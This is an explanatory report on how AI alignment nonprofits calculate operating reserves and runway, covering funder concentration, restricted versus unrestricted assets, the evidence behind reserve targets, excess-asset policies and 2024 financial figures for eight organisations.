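# Operating reserves and runway at AI alignment nonprofits

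## What are operating reserves and runway, and how are they calculated?

An operating reserve is money that a nonprofit can spend freely and sets aside for a shortfall or an unplanned opportunity. Runway is how long the organisation could keep operating on the money it has, usually assuming it receives no more donations. Both matter more than usual to AI alignment nonprofits, which can lose most of their income if a single donor stops giving.

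Alignment nonprofits work on making advanced AI systems do what people intend, and on limiting the damage if they do not. Some do mathematical or experimental research. Others train newcomers, run offices and forums for the field, or press governments for regulation. Nearly all of this is skilled desk work, so salaries are usually the largest cost, though experimental groups also spend heavily on computing power. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving, the field's biggest funder, was urging grantees to budget more for salaries and computing power (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*).

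Hardly any AI alignment work has a paying customer. Coefficient Giving (2025) explains that the work relies on philanthropy because frontier companies quickly collect the rewards of more capable AI, while the risks are uncertain, distant and mostly borne by other people. Few philanthropists fund it. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a grantmaking platform, has figures for eight funders' giving in 2025. These total about $566 million, of which $409 million, or roughly 70%, came from Coefficient Giving. The figures are rough, since some money passes through two funders and some of Coefficient's went to other catastrophic risks, but its share would still be large even if they were off by a good deal. The bulletin's estimates for 2026 put that share at a little over half, as newer funders grow.

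An organisation can depend entirely on one funder. Resolution, an alignment research group, started in 2026 with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes the funder as its "sole funder to start".

### The main funders

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to GiveWell (2017), it became independent in June 2017. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and Good Ventures is still its largest funder.

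The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has organised grant rounds since 2019, in which part-time evaluators recommend how to spend money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Most of it goes to reducing existential risk from AI. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Coefficient Giving, joined as a second funder in 2026 and, according to Manifund, is providing $29 million of that year's $63 million main round. A nonprofit with grants from both SFF and Coefficient Giving may therefore have less diverse income than it appears to.

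The FTX Future Fund was the philanthropic arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. It opened in February 2022 with plans to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, *Announcing the Future Fund*). *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reports 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the end of June, including about $20 million for AI. The fund shut down when FTX collapsed that November.

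### From net assets to spendable money

Net assets are what an organisation owns minus what it owes. American accounting rules divide them into two classes, with and without donor restrictions. Restricted funds are gifts that the charity may spend only on a stated purpose or after a stated date. Funds restricted by date may have no required purpose, and the usual example is next year's instalment of a three-year grant. *Support Us*, the donor page of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, gives examples of funds restricted by purpose. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres and $600,000 for computing, alongside $22.7 million of general support. Epoch cannot spend the money for the tracker or computing on unrelated research, even if it runs short of cash.

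Board-designated funds look similar to restricted funds in a set of accounts but are far less binding. The charity's own board has set aside unrestricted money, perhaps for repairs or a new programme, and can release it. The Greater Washington Society of CPAs' *Board-Designated Operating Reserve Policy Toolkit for Small & Midsize Nonprofit Organizations* (2023) uses the term "operating reserve" only for money that a board has formally designated in this way. In everyday usage, the term also covers unrestricted savings that no board has designated.

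To find out how much a board could designate, the toolkit starts from total net assets and subtracts, in order:

1. gifts with donor restrictions;
2. property and equipment, less any loans on them;
3. money the board has already designated for something else;
4. whatever will not turn into cash soon, such as distant pledges, prepaid bills and stock;
5. the cash that day-to-day operations need.

In the toolkit's sample accounts, an imaginary charity has net assets of $485,995 but only $140,000 in its operating reserve, or 29% of that total. Of the net assets, $53,000 is for a summer project, $211,240 is property and equipment, and $25,000 is a maintenance fund. That leaves $196,755, of which $150,000 is designated as the operating reserve. The charity has borrowed $10,000 from that reserve to pay current bills, which leaves $140,000 in cash.

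Accountants call the intermediate figure in this calculation liquid unrestricted net assets, or LUNA. New York Nonprofit Press' *The Key to Long-Term Financial Health* (2012) recommends tracking unrestricted reserves because some of a charity's cash may be restricted to particular purposes. GRF CPAs & Advisors' *Unrestricted Net Assets and Key Financial Ratios Help Nonprofits Focus* (2018) presents months of LUNA alongside months of cash, which is all cash divided by average monthly expenses. An organisation whose cash is mostly restricted project grants can have many months of cash but few months of LUNA. The reverse also happens, since LUNA can include money that donors owe but haven't yet sent.

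Net assets can overstate what a charity has available to spend, most obviously when they include property. A building adds to net assets, but the charity can use it to meet payroll only by selling it or borrowing against it. Either may take months, and the charity may get poor terms if it is visibly desperate for cash.

Promised grants are harder to judge. Under American accounting rules, an unconditional promise counts as income when the donor makes it, so a multi-year grant can raise net assets well before the cash arrives. A conditional promise stays out of the accounts until the charity meets the condition, though the director may already have budgeted for it. Such promises are common in this field. In 2025 SFF recommended $34.33 million in grants, including $9.71 million in matching pledges, which pay out only in proportion to what other donors give. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025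 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,133,000 for Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Palisade had already received $205,000 of this, and the other $928,000 was a matching pledge. At a one-to-one rate, Palisade would have had to raise another $928,000 elsewhere to collect it all. NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* reports that $108 million of Resolution's grant is base funding and the remaining $52 million is tied to hiring targets and computing needs.

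Even an unconditional promise is not the same as cash, because the funder may withdraw it or become unable to pay. SFF announced its 2026 recommendations on 30 September and withdrew one three days later over the recipient's public statements. The Future Fund's failure was much larger. When its staff resigned in November 2022, Beckstead and colleagues wrote that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor." A grantee that had counted those commitments as reserves learned that week that its runway might be shorter than it had calculated.

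### Burn rate and runway

Gross burn is everything an organisation spends in a month or a year. Net burn subtracts the income it expects over the same period. Runway is then a division:

**runway in months = spendable money ÷ monthly burn**

Gross burn gives the runway with no new income, and net burn gives the runway if the expected income arrives. The operating reserve ratio is calculated in almost the same way. In the Greater Washington Society of CPAs' example, a charity has $75,000 available and spends $600,000 a year, or $50,000 a month. Its reserve is one and a half months of spending, or 12.5% of the annual budget.

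The arithmetic is simple, and the disagreements are about which figures to use. Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective causes, defines its runway as the time until its operating reserves would run out if it received no further operating income. It bases costs on a best-guess budget for the coming years, including planned growth. The CPAs' toolkit is more permissive on costs and allows last year's actual spending in place of this year's budget. The choice makes little difference for a stable organisation, but it matters for one that is growing quickly. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, said in October 2026 that it had grown from 6 to 20 staff in six months and planned to reach about 50 within a year, so last year's payroll would be a very poor guide to how long its money will last.

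Under the toolkit, a charity can leave depreciation and lasting in-kind gifts out of its expenses, because losing them would not require it to spend cash. It must include anything it would soon have to pay to replace. By that rule, a charity with free computing credits that expire in the spring would count their value in its burn rate now.

### A worked example

A hypothetical alignment nonprofit has $6 million in the bank, $2 million of which a donor has restricted to a project that has not begun. It spends $4 million a year, none of it on that project.

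| What it assumes | Calculation | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| The whole balance is available; no new income | $6M ÷ $4M = 1.5 years | 18 months |
| Only unrestricted money is available; no new income | ($6M − $2M) ÷ $4M = 1 year | 12 months |
| Unrestricted money, with $1M a year of assured income | $4M ÷ ($4M − $1M) = 1.33 years | 16 months |
| Unrestricted money, with the budget up to $5M and no income | $4M ÷ $5M = 0.8 years | 9.6 months |
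| Unrestricted money, with $500,000 kept for closing down, at the $4M budget | ($4M − $0.5M) ÷ $4M = 0.875 years | 10.5 months |

The figure of 18 months is wrong for almost any practical purpose, because the $2 million cannot pay existing staff for existing work, and the project will add costs of its own once it starts. Restricted money does extend runway, however, when it pays for something already in the burn rate. If the donor had given the $2 million for a programme that the organisation already runs at $1 million a year, the gift would cover a quarter of the present budget for two years. General funds would then have to cover only $3 million a year and would last 16 months.

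The 16-month figure based on assured income also depends on when that income arrives. It is correct if the $1 million comes in evenly, but if the money comes as one cheque in month thirteen, the organisation runs out of money it is free to spend at the end of month twelve, before the cheque arrives. An annual average does not show this gap, so finance staff also keep a month-by-month cash forecast.

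The adjustments can be combined. With both the $5 million budget and the closing costs, the runway is $3.5 million ÷ $5 million, or 8.4 months. The same bank balance can therefore give a runway of 8.4 to 18 months, so saying that an organisation "has a year of runway" means little without explaining how the figure was calculated.

### What reserves are for

The most routine use of reserves is to cover a late grant. Nonprofit Accounting Basics gives the example of reimbursable grants, which a charity can accept only if it can cover its spending until the funder repays it. Alignment funders also have unplanned delays. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds some safety research, was due to decide on two calls for proposals in the summer of 2026, but by 1 November Manifund could find no announced awardees from either. SFF's chief executive acknowledged that problems with its 2026 process had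 also delayed decisions.

When a nonprofit draws on its reserve to cover a late grant, it can replenish the reserve once the grant arrives. If it loses a funder, that money isn't replaced, and the reserve only gives it time to find another funder or shrink. A nonprofit can lose a funder without any scandal. The Long-Term Future Fund, a source of small grants to the field, gave $5–6 million a year through 2024 and about $1.2 million in 2025, then closed in August 2026.

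Reserves also help a nonprofit hire. A researcher who leaves a company job or moves country to join one will want to know that the salary will last, and a director with three months of money can't promise that. Reserves also let a nonprofit act on sudden opportunities, such as a strong candidate who has another offer or a bill that comes up for a hearing next month, when applying for a grant is often too slow. Applications to SFF's main 2026 round closed on 22 April, and the recommendations came out more than five months later. SFF also runs a faster programme, and other funders now decide small grants within days, so reserves matter most for large or unusual expenses.

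The last use is an orderly closure. The organisation has to give staff their final pay, settle its leases, archive its research and agree with donors what happens to unspent restricted gifts. The organisation in the example keeps $500,000 for this, so it has to begin closing at ten and a half months, while it still has that much free cash. If its contracts require two months' notice at full pay, and the $500,000 does not include that pay, the board must decide by the middle of the ninth month.

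## How do nonprofits decide how much to hold, and does the evidence support the usual targets?

The usual advice to American nonprofits is to keep three to six months of spending in reserve. A committee chose the lower figure in 2008 by judgement rather than deriving it from data. Later research suggests that three months is too little for organisations whose income can fall suddenly, but it can't show how much protection each extra month adds.

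### Where three to six months comes from

The Nonprofit Operating Reserves Initiative Workgroup's *Maintaining Nonprofit Operating Reserves* (2008) suggests a minimum reserve of 25% of the annual budget, or three months of spending. Nearly 60 American accountants, charity managers, funders and researchers had formed the group that spring to agree on a standard measure of reserves. They reached their positions by consensus, and the white paper contains no calculation to support the 25% minimum. A later team updated the accompanying guidance in the Initiative's *Operating Reserves Policy Toolkit* (2023).

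The minimum reserve applies at the lowest point of the year. Suppose a charity spends evenly and receives its whole income as one grant each January. To have three months of spending left when the next grant is due, it must hold enough for 15 months right after a grant arrives.

The Workgroup also insisted that the right level above the minimum depends on the organisation. An appendix by Richard Larkin, one of the accountants, lists reasons to hold more, such as volatile income, a poor record of forecasting and a lack of backup funding. Larkin counts dependence on a single donor for 10% or more of the annual budget as an example of volatile income, and many alignment nonprofits depend on one donor for far more than that. Larkin writes that an organisation can manage with less if it has a bank credit line or a foundation that would help when asked, but that it should put that plan in writing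 and name the sources. The group objected "adamantly" to anyone using the ratio to rate or compare charities.

The white paper does not set a six-month target. Candid, which publishes information about nonprofits, describes three to six months as a commonly used goal in *How much should my nonprofit have in its operating reserve?*, and academic papers call six months a rule of thumb. Candid adds that reserves should "solve timing problems, not deficit problems." On this view, a charity should use its reserve to replace lost income only if it has a plan to find new money or cut costs soon. Three to six months of expenses is a reasonable reserve for covering late payments, but an alignment nonprofit that loses its main funder may need much more.

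### Upper limits

Candid puts the upper limit at two years' budget. The BBB Wise Giving Alliance, which evaluates American charities, allows more. Its *Standards for Charitable Accountability* (2015) tell charities not to accumulate money they could use for current programmes. Under the tenth standard, a charity's available unrestricted net assets should be no more than three times the higher of its past year's expenses and its current year's budget. A charity that spent $4 million last year and has budgeted $5 million for this one could therefore hold up to $15 million. The Alliance's *Wise Giving Guide* (2025) featured a project to revise the standards, so the ceiling may have changed.

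The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, says in *Charity reserves* (last updated June 2023) that no single level or range is right for all charities. Trustees have to work out their own target from forecasts of income and spending, the reliability of each source of income, and the likelihood and consequences of a shortfall. They must state in the annual report how much they hold and why, even if they choose to hold nothing. Those with a low target should also have a plan for an orderly closure. When reserves look too high, the Commission usually suspects that the trustees have explained them badly or are struggling to spend the money. Because compliance depends on the trustees' reasons, three years of reserves could be acceptable and an unjustified six months might not be.

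Many British charities report their reserves poorly. In January 2018 the Charity Commission drew a random sample of 106 charities with incomes above £500,000 and read their accounts for 2016. Nearly 97% mentioned a reserves policy (IAS Plus, *Charity Commission publishes the results of a review*, 2018), but fewer than two-thirds gave the required information and fewer than a quarter stated the correct figure (Charity Commission, *Charity reserves policies*). Many trustees seemed to treat all unrestricted funds as reserves, including money tied up in buildings. These were fairly large charities, so a small research group with no finance staff could easily make the same mistake.

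### How much nonprofits hold, and which hold more

For its 2008 white paper, the Workgroup examined 2003 tax returns from 3,154 nonprofits in Washington, D.C., and found that 1,516 (48%) ended the year with reserves below the paper's three-month minimum. Of these, 520 had negative reserves, meaning that, excluding property, they had no unrestricted funds and were relying on debt or restricted gifts.

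More recent figures look similar, though they measure cash. Over half of the respondents to the Nonprofit Finance Fund's *State of the Nonprofit Sector Survey* (2025) had three months of cash or less, and 18% had one month or less. The survey received answers from 2,206 organisations between 30 January and 14 March 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Colliding Crises Are Straining Nonprofit Finances, Survey Finds* (2025). Some of that cash may have been restricted, but some organisations may also have had investments they could sell.

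Two large studies have examined which nonprofits save more. Calabrese found in *Running on Empty* that many nonprofits hold no operating reserves. Reserves were smaller among organisations that relied on concentrated public funding, could borrow, or owned endowments and fixed assets. Some of this is sensible, since a charity that can borrow needs to save less. Small reserves are more worrying among charities with concentrated public funding if they depend on a few contracts, but these charities may regard government as a safe payer.

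Grizzle, Sloan and Kim (2015), in *Financial factors that influence the size of nonprofit operating reserves*, used 460,437 annual observations from 1998 to 2003. Reserves rose with an organisation's age, its surpluses and the share of its spending that went on administration. They fell with debt, size and donations. Calabrese had found that size was not an important predictor, so the evidence on size is mixed. The result on donations matters more for alignment groups, which depend on them. Charities that relied on donations saved less, even though donors can stop giving at any time. This may be because donors dislike giving to a charity that already has money in the bank, or because charities with little money work harder at raising it, but the correlation can't show which.

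In *Surviving the Black Swan Event*, Irvin and Furneaux (2021) calculated how much nonprofits in 25 subsectors should save, based on how much revenue varied in each. The targets differed sharply, and the highest was a full year of expenses. They concluded that three months could be far too little for some organisations. Their method is a better basis for a target than custom, but a subsector average is a poor guide to how much an organisation with one funder should hold.

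For a single organisation, a rough version of the calculation is:

**months of reserve needed = share of income lost × months needed to replace it**

This assumes that the organisation was breaking even and makes no cuts while it looks for new money. If it loses a donor who gave 10% of its income and takes nine months to replace that donor, it needs 0.9 months of reserves. If the donor gave 70%, it needs 6.3 months. So three months can be ample for a charity with ten equal donors and far too little for one that depends on a single foundation, even if both have the same budget. Replacement time is hard to estimate, especially in a field with so few large funders.

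### Did reserves protect staff and programmes?

The best evidence on recessions comes from *Do operating reserves stabilize spending by nonprofit organizations?* (Calabrese, 2018), which used tax filings from 1995 to 2011 to compare each nonprofit's spending with its own trend. That period includes the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009. When spending fell below trend, nonprofits with operating reserves used them to narrow the gap, but the effect was small. Calabrese concluded that six months of reserves is too little to keep all spending on trend in bad times, though it may soften the fall while managers look for other solutions. The study also found no significant evidence for the common worry that managers will use large reserves to enrich themselves.

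Calabrese compared each organisation with itself over time, so a permanent trait, such as having a cautious founder, can't explain the result, but a change in management could. For example, if a new finance director builds up savings and also plans spending more carefully, the estimated effect of the savings would include some of the effect of the planning.

An ordinary recession is also a fairly mild test of whether a reserve is large enough. NC State's *Key Trait Links Nonprofits That Bounce Back More Slowly From Economic Downturns* describes a study of more than 500,000 American nonprofits between 1989 and 2018, which found that the sector generally recovered fairly quickly after recessions. Organisations that depended more on investment income took longer. The study did not test reserves directly. A recession usually takes part of a charity's income for a year or two, while an alignment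 nonprofit may lose most of its income to a single funding decision. If six months of reserves did not fully protect ordinary charities in a recession, they are unlikely to protect an alignment group from that larger loss.

The pandemic was a harsher test. Kim and Mason's *Are you ready* (2020) examined how operating reserves related to its immediate impact on arts and human services organisations. Their later summary in Route Fifty, *Federal Support Has Shored up Nonprofits During the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2021), reports that nonprofits with larger reserves were more likely to avoid layoffs and programme cuts.

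The timing limits what this survey can show. NORPanel's *COVID-19 and Nonprofits* (2020), which seems to be a preliminary report on the same survey, gives 614 responses between 20 April and 8 May 2020. That was only weeks into the crisis, and some of the reported layoffs were ones managers expected but had not yet made. Respondents estimated their reserves at about six months on average, but they may not all have meant the same thing by "reserves". *Nonprofit Leader Perceptions of Operating Reserves and Their Substitutes* found that academics, consultants and practitioners can differ dramatically in how they put the idea of a reserve into practice.

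By the end of 2020, government money had made the effect of reserves harder to see. An organisation that kept its staff that year may have had savings, a forgivable loan, a generous funder or all of these. In a second survey, of 573 nonprofits in November and December, Kim and Mason found that more than 60% had received Paycheck Protection Program loans, which the government forgave if the borrower spent enough on wages. About a third of the nonprofits had still dismissed or furloughed staff. In February 2021, the Center for Effective Philanthropy, which surveys grantees for foundations, found from 163 leaders' responses that extra support from government, foundations and individual donors had helped nonprofits do better than their leaders originally expected (*Persevering through Crisis*, 2021). The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Most Nonprofits Emerging From Pandemic Wounded but Still Operating*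 reports that 38% of those leaders' organisations had drawn down reserves, 31% had laid off or furloughed staff and 58% had reduced services.

Hoang, Maher and Nkrumah (2024), in *Examining Nonprofit Financial Condition and Resiliency Strategies in Response to COVID-19*, tried to account for other differences between organisations. They surveyed nonprofits in Nebraska and Iowa and matched the answers to tax data. Their test of reserves used 63 organisations that rated their own reserves on a five-step scale from none to more than a year. Reserves about one step higher were associated with a 1.3-point lower chance of disrupted services and a 5.8-point lower chance of disrupted supplies, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. Organisations with larger reserves were less likely to have received relief money, perhaps because they needed it less, and less likely to have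 hired extra staff.

Hoang and colleagues conclude that reserves make service cuts less likely, a stronger claim than these estimates support. But the study is also too weak to show that reserves don't help, because a sample of 63 could easily miss a moderate benefit. Organisations reported their reserves in October 2020, so one that had already spent its savings to keep going would have looked like one that had saved little. Lockdowns also caused much of the disruption that year. Larger reserves could not have kept a museum open when it had to close, although they might have helped it keep its staff.

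In all these studies, it is also hard to separate the effect of reserves from that of good management. A capable director is likely to save in good years, spot trouble early and keep donors informed, so the organisation would probably keep more of its staff in a crisis even if the savings made little difference. Consistent with this, Grizzle and colleagues found that nonprofits with larger reserves were also older and ran larger surpluses. Reserves can also look less useful than they were if organisations save because they know their income is fragile and then do badly. Hoang and colleagues also point out that nonprofits with strong reserves may be more likely to answer surveys like theirs and Kim and Mason's.

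A funder could get a clearer answer by giving reserve grants to some applicants at random and tracking the rest for comparison. The Kendeda Fund, an American foundation, has paid for grantees' reserves, and its *Operating Reserves for Organizational Resilience* reports an "outsize impact". But the evidence is mainly testimony from the grantees, who have good reason to speak well of money they have just received.

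The cuts in American government funding in 2025 are a closer parallel to the risk that alignment groups face, because a funder decided to withdraw the money. About a third of nonprofits lost government funding or had it delayed or stopped in the first four to six months of the year, according to an Urban Institute analysis cited by Candid. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Third of U.S. Nonprofits That Serve Communities Lost Government Funding* reports that, of those affected, 29% had already reduced staff and 21% were serving fewer people when they answered a survey between April and June. The figures don't show how much these organisations had saved, but they suggest that a lost grant can lead to layoffs within months, often before a charity could complete a normal round of applications to other funders.

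Overall, this research gives moderate support for holding some reserves but very little for any particular number of months. The case for an alignment nonprofit holding more than six months of reserves is based mostly on calculations about its donors.

### Rules for giving away the excess

A few organisations in and around effective altruism have also set a written ceiling on their reserves and promised to give away anything above it. They do this to reassure donors that an extra gift will do some good even if the organisation doesn't need it. GiveWell has had such a policy since 2011 and last updated it in July 2024.

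Under GiveWell's policy (2011), staff count unrestricted assets, excluding those in its donor-advised fund, and forecast spending and income month by month. At every point in the next 12 months, GiveWell wants to have enough left to cover the following 12 months. Anything beyond that is excess. The board checks for excess at least once a year, when it approves the budget, and votes to set it aside irrevocably for grants to other organisations. If the money came from an unusual transaction, such as a sale of assets, the board can wait up to a year before setting it aside.

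The rule can be written as a formula. Let A be unrestricted assets today, E(t) the total spending expected over the next t months, and R(t) the total income expected over the same months. After t months the balance will be A + R(t) − E(t). It has to cover the following 12 months of spending, which come to E(t + 12) − E(t). Rearranging gives the amount needed today:

**A ≥ E(t + 12) − R(t), for every month t from 1 to 12**

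The threshold is the largest value that the right-hand side takes in any of those months. Anything above it is excess.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning and has been the fiscal sponsor, or legal home, of Lightcone Infrastructure, adopted nearly the same rule. CFAR's "Excess assets" policy includes two worked examples that also appear in GiveWell's, both about an organisation that spends $30,000 a month.

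| Expected income | Month that sets the threshold | Spending to cover | Income received by then | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 24 × $30,000 = $720,000 | $0 | $720,000 |
| $500,000 in month 6 | 5 | 17 × $30,000 = $510,000 | $0 | $510,000 |

With no income, the "12-month" rule is hardest to meet in month 12. The organisation must get through the year and still have $360,000, enough for another 12 months, so it needs two years of spending, or $720,000, today. If $500,000 is due in month six, the rule is hardest to meet at the end of month five, just before the money arrives. The organisation will have spent $150,000 by then and must still have $360,000, so it needs $510,000 today. Meeting the rule in month 12 would require only $220,000 today, because the gift would cover the other $500,000. The expected gift of $500,000 therefore lowers the threshold by only $210,000.

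GiveWell's treatment of future income has become less clear. The 2017 version counted the 12 further months as if "revenue were to cease entirely." The 2024 version takes projected revenue into account for those months. Read literally, the newer version would also count the $500,000 towards the year after month five, which would lower the threshold in the second example to $220,000. But GiveWell kept the $510,000 example, so the formula above follows the older, stricter reading.

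CFAR's policy is undated, but it uses GiveWell's older wording, which suggests that CFAR wrote it before 2024. So it is weak evidence of what CFAR does now.

Giving What We Can has a simpler rule. If its runway stays above two years for at least a month, it gives away the excess. Its research team recommends where the money should go and the chief executive approves it. The board must also approve anything over $50,000. The policy is undated, but the organisation reviews it every year.

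Giving What We Can counts no income until it arrives, so at $30,000 a month its ceiling would be $720,000 in both of CFAR's examples. GiveWell's threshold falls when it expects a large gift, so it may give money away before the gift arrives. If the gift doesn't come, GiveWell can't take back what its board has set aside. It tries to limit this risk by forecasting conservatively. An alignment group with one main funder would face a greater risk if it relied on a forecast, so Giving What We Can's version would be safer for it.

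GiveWell's *What If We Have Extra?* reports that the organisation moved more than $140 million of unrestricted money to global health programmes from 2018 through 2023, more than twice what it spent on its own operations in those years. That total reflects both this policy and a second rule, under which no donor may cover more than 20% of GiveWell's projected operating expenses and anything above the cap goes to grants. GiveWell could turn down operating money because so many donors offered it. Most alignment nonprofits could not apply a 20% cap without losing much of their budget.

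### What growth costs

A reserve target measured in months of spending rises with an organisation's budget. Under a two-year target, such as the one the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses, an organisation that adds a dollar to its annual budget has to raise three extra dollars in the first year, one to spend and two to hold in reserve. In each later year, it has to raise only the extra dollar of spending.

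A nonprofit with a $4 million budget and a two-year reserve holds $8 million. If it expands its budget to $5 million, its reserve target rises to $10 million. That year it must raise $7 million, $5 million to spend and $2 million to save. After that it needs only $5 million a year, provided it stops growing. If it expands without adding to the reserve, its $8 million will last about 19 months instead of 24.

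A nonprofit that grows fast must raise much more to keep a full two-year reserve. The table shows how much it must raise in a year for each $1 million of its previous budget.

| Growth in budget | To spend | To add to reserves | Total to raise | Share going to reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.1M | $0.2M | $1.3M | 15% |
| 50% | $1.5M | $1.0M | $2.5M | 40% |
| 100% | $2.0M | $2.0M | $4.0M | 50% |

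With a three-month target, a nonprofit that doubled its budget from $1 million to $2 million would need to add only $250,000 to reserves, or 11% of what it raised. GiveWell, a larger organisation, increased its annual operating budget from $4.6 million in 2018 to $18.8 million in 2023. A flat reserve of two years' spending would have had to rise from $9.2 million to $37.6 million. GiveWell's rule would have required less, since it counts some expected income.

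An organisation that includes planned hiring in its forecasts has to start saving before the new staff arrive. Suppose a group following Giving What We Can's rule spends $30,000 a month now and plans to spend $40,000 a month from next year. Two years of runway would then require $840,000 now instead of $720,000, a year before any new salaries are due. This gives the group time to raise the money, but its runway falls on the day it approves the plan.

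Few nonprofits could build a two-year reserve out of ordinary surpluses. The Workgroup estimated that a charity with no savings could reach the recommended three-month minimum in five to six years by running a surplus of about 5% a year. At that rate, two years of reserves would take about 40 years, even if the budget never grew. An alignment nonprofit that wants two years of reserves therefore needs a donor willing to give much more than the nonprofit plans to spend.

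## How many months of spending do alignment nonprofits hold?

At the end of 2024, eight nonprofits in or close to AI alignment had net assets equal to 3.5 to 31 months of that year's spending. Some of the highest figures include a lot of restricted money. Public records list unrestricted funds separately for five of the eight, and those funds covered 3.5 to 15 months, with a median of about 11.

Most of these figures come from Form 990, the public return that American charities file each year with the tax authority. The figures for FAR.AI, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the AI Futures Project come from Siviq, a website that republishes the returns. Redwood Research's come from ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* and METR's from ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Both ProPublica summaries leave out the split between restricted and unrestricted funds. The figures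 for the other three organizations come from audited accounts: Foresight Institute (2026), Future of Life Institute's *2024 FLI Audited Financials* and Center on Long-term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024).

The eight nonprofits do different kinds of work. ARC does theoretical alignment research, and in 2024 it spun off METR, which measures what AI agents can do. FAR.AI does technical research and runs a shared office in Berkeley. Redwood studies how people could manage powerful AI systems that act against human interests. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) tries to prevent the worst outcomes, such as catastrophic conflict between AI systems, and the AI Futures Project writes forecasts. The Future of Life Institute is mainly an advocate and funder, and the Foresight Institute is a technology nonprofit with an AI safety programme. The table includes these last two, which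 are adjacent to the field, for comparison.

| Organisation | Spending in 2024 | Total net assets | Unrestricted net assets | Months covered by total | Months covered by unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | $17.39M | $5.09M | $5.09M | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| ARC | $9.05M | $3.30M | $3.30M | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| FAR.AI | $8.60M | $22.46M | $7.66M | 31.3 | 10.7 |
| METR | $8.23M | $5.40M | not shown | 7.9 | – |
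| Foresight Institute | $3.75M | $8.88M | $4.67M | 28.4 | 14.9 |
| Redwood Research | $2.92M | $6.50M | not shown | 26.7 | – |
| CLR | £2.36M | £2.64M | £2.52M | 13.5 | 12.8 |
| AI Futures Project | $226,000 | $534,000 | not shown | 28.3 | – |

The Future of Life Institute's spending is its income minus the rise in its net assets. All balances are for 31 December 2024.

All five nonprofits with a known unrestricted balance held more than the three-month minimum that the Workgroup suggested in 2008. The Future of Life Institute and ARC were within the usual range of three to six months, and the other three held considerably more. This is a stronger position than the typical American charity's, but these organisations are also more vulnerable to losing a single donor.

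### The gap between total and unrestricted money at FAR.AI

FAR.AI's total net assets would cover 31.3 months of spending, and its unrestricted net assets only 10.7. Donors had restricted $14.80 million of its $22.46 million, or about two-thirds:

- **total:** $22.46M ÷ $8.60M × 12 = 31.3 months
- **unrestricted:** $7.66M ÷ $8.60M × 12 = 10.7 months

Even the lower figure includes about $139,000 of equipment, prepaid bills and intangible assets, which FAR.AI can't spend. Subtracting them leaves 10.5 months. The $3.08 million that others owed FAR.AI at the end of the year is a larger uncertainty, because the return doesn't show how much of it is restricted. If none of it is, FAR.AI had only about $4.4 million of unrestricted money on hand, or 6.2 months of spending, until those payments arrived.

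FAR.AI had $19.40 million in savings and short-term investments, enough for 27 months of spending, but much of that must have been restricted too, so counting cash would not have solved the problem.

FAR.AI's spending tripled in 2024, from $2.80 million to $8.60 million, while its unrestricted net assets grew by less than half. Measured against each year's spending, those unrestricted net assets fell from 23 months to under 11. Total net assets rose from 29 months to 31, so the total alone would suggest that FAR.AI had become slightly safer.

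How worrying this is depends on how much of the restricted money pays for work already included in the $8.60 million, because that part extends FAR.AI's runway. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, a list of grants compiled from funders' tax returns, includes a $14.42 million grant made through National Philanthropic Trust for "public, societal benefit". The amount is close to FAR.AI's restricted balance, but Grantable dates the grant to 2025, so the balance may come from a different gift.

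### What targets do they set?

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has published three reserve thresholds, which measure slightly different things. Under the reserves policy in its annual report, CLR must always keep at least three months of operating expenses in its own bank accounts, and must have at least six months when it also counts receivables, committed funding and money that regranting partners hold for it. In its fundraising appeal at the end of 2025, it gave a target of 12 months of reserves.

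CLR's unrestricted funds at the end of 2024 equalled 12.8 months of its total spending that year, just above the 12-month target. CLR puts three months of operating expenses at about £452,000, which implies £1.81 million a year. At that rate, its bank balance less what it owed would have lasted about 15 months, five times the minimum in its policy. But CLR's total spending was £2.36 million, and its £128,874 of grants to others explains only part of the difference.

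When CLR's trustees signed the accounts in October 2025, they reported more than 12 months of reserves at the planned rate of spending. That figure included receivables and money held by regranting partners, so it is not directly comparable with the 15 months of spending CLR held in the bank at the end of 2024. CLR's reserves may have shrunk by October 2025, or the trustees may only have been confirming that CLR met its target.

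In its 2025 appeal, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) sought $400,000 to expand and to maintain its 12-month reserve target. According to the version on LessWrong, CLR wanted to hire one to three empirical researchers, one conceptual researcher and a community coordinator, and to pay for computing. If CLR was exactly at its target, it would have to save a dollar for every dollar it added to its annual budget to stay there, so $400,000 would support only $200,000 a year of new spending. That is unlikely to pay for three to five people and their computing, so CLR was presumably counting on other income as well.

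CLR's target of 12 months is double the upper end of the usual three-to-six-month advice and half the two years that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute aims for. It seems reasonable for a group that depends on a few foundations. By the rough formula for replacing lost income, it would cover the loss of a donor who gave two-thirds of the budget, if CLR took 18 months to find a replacement and made no cuts in the meantime.

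### Why a high ratio may not mean a large reserve

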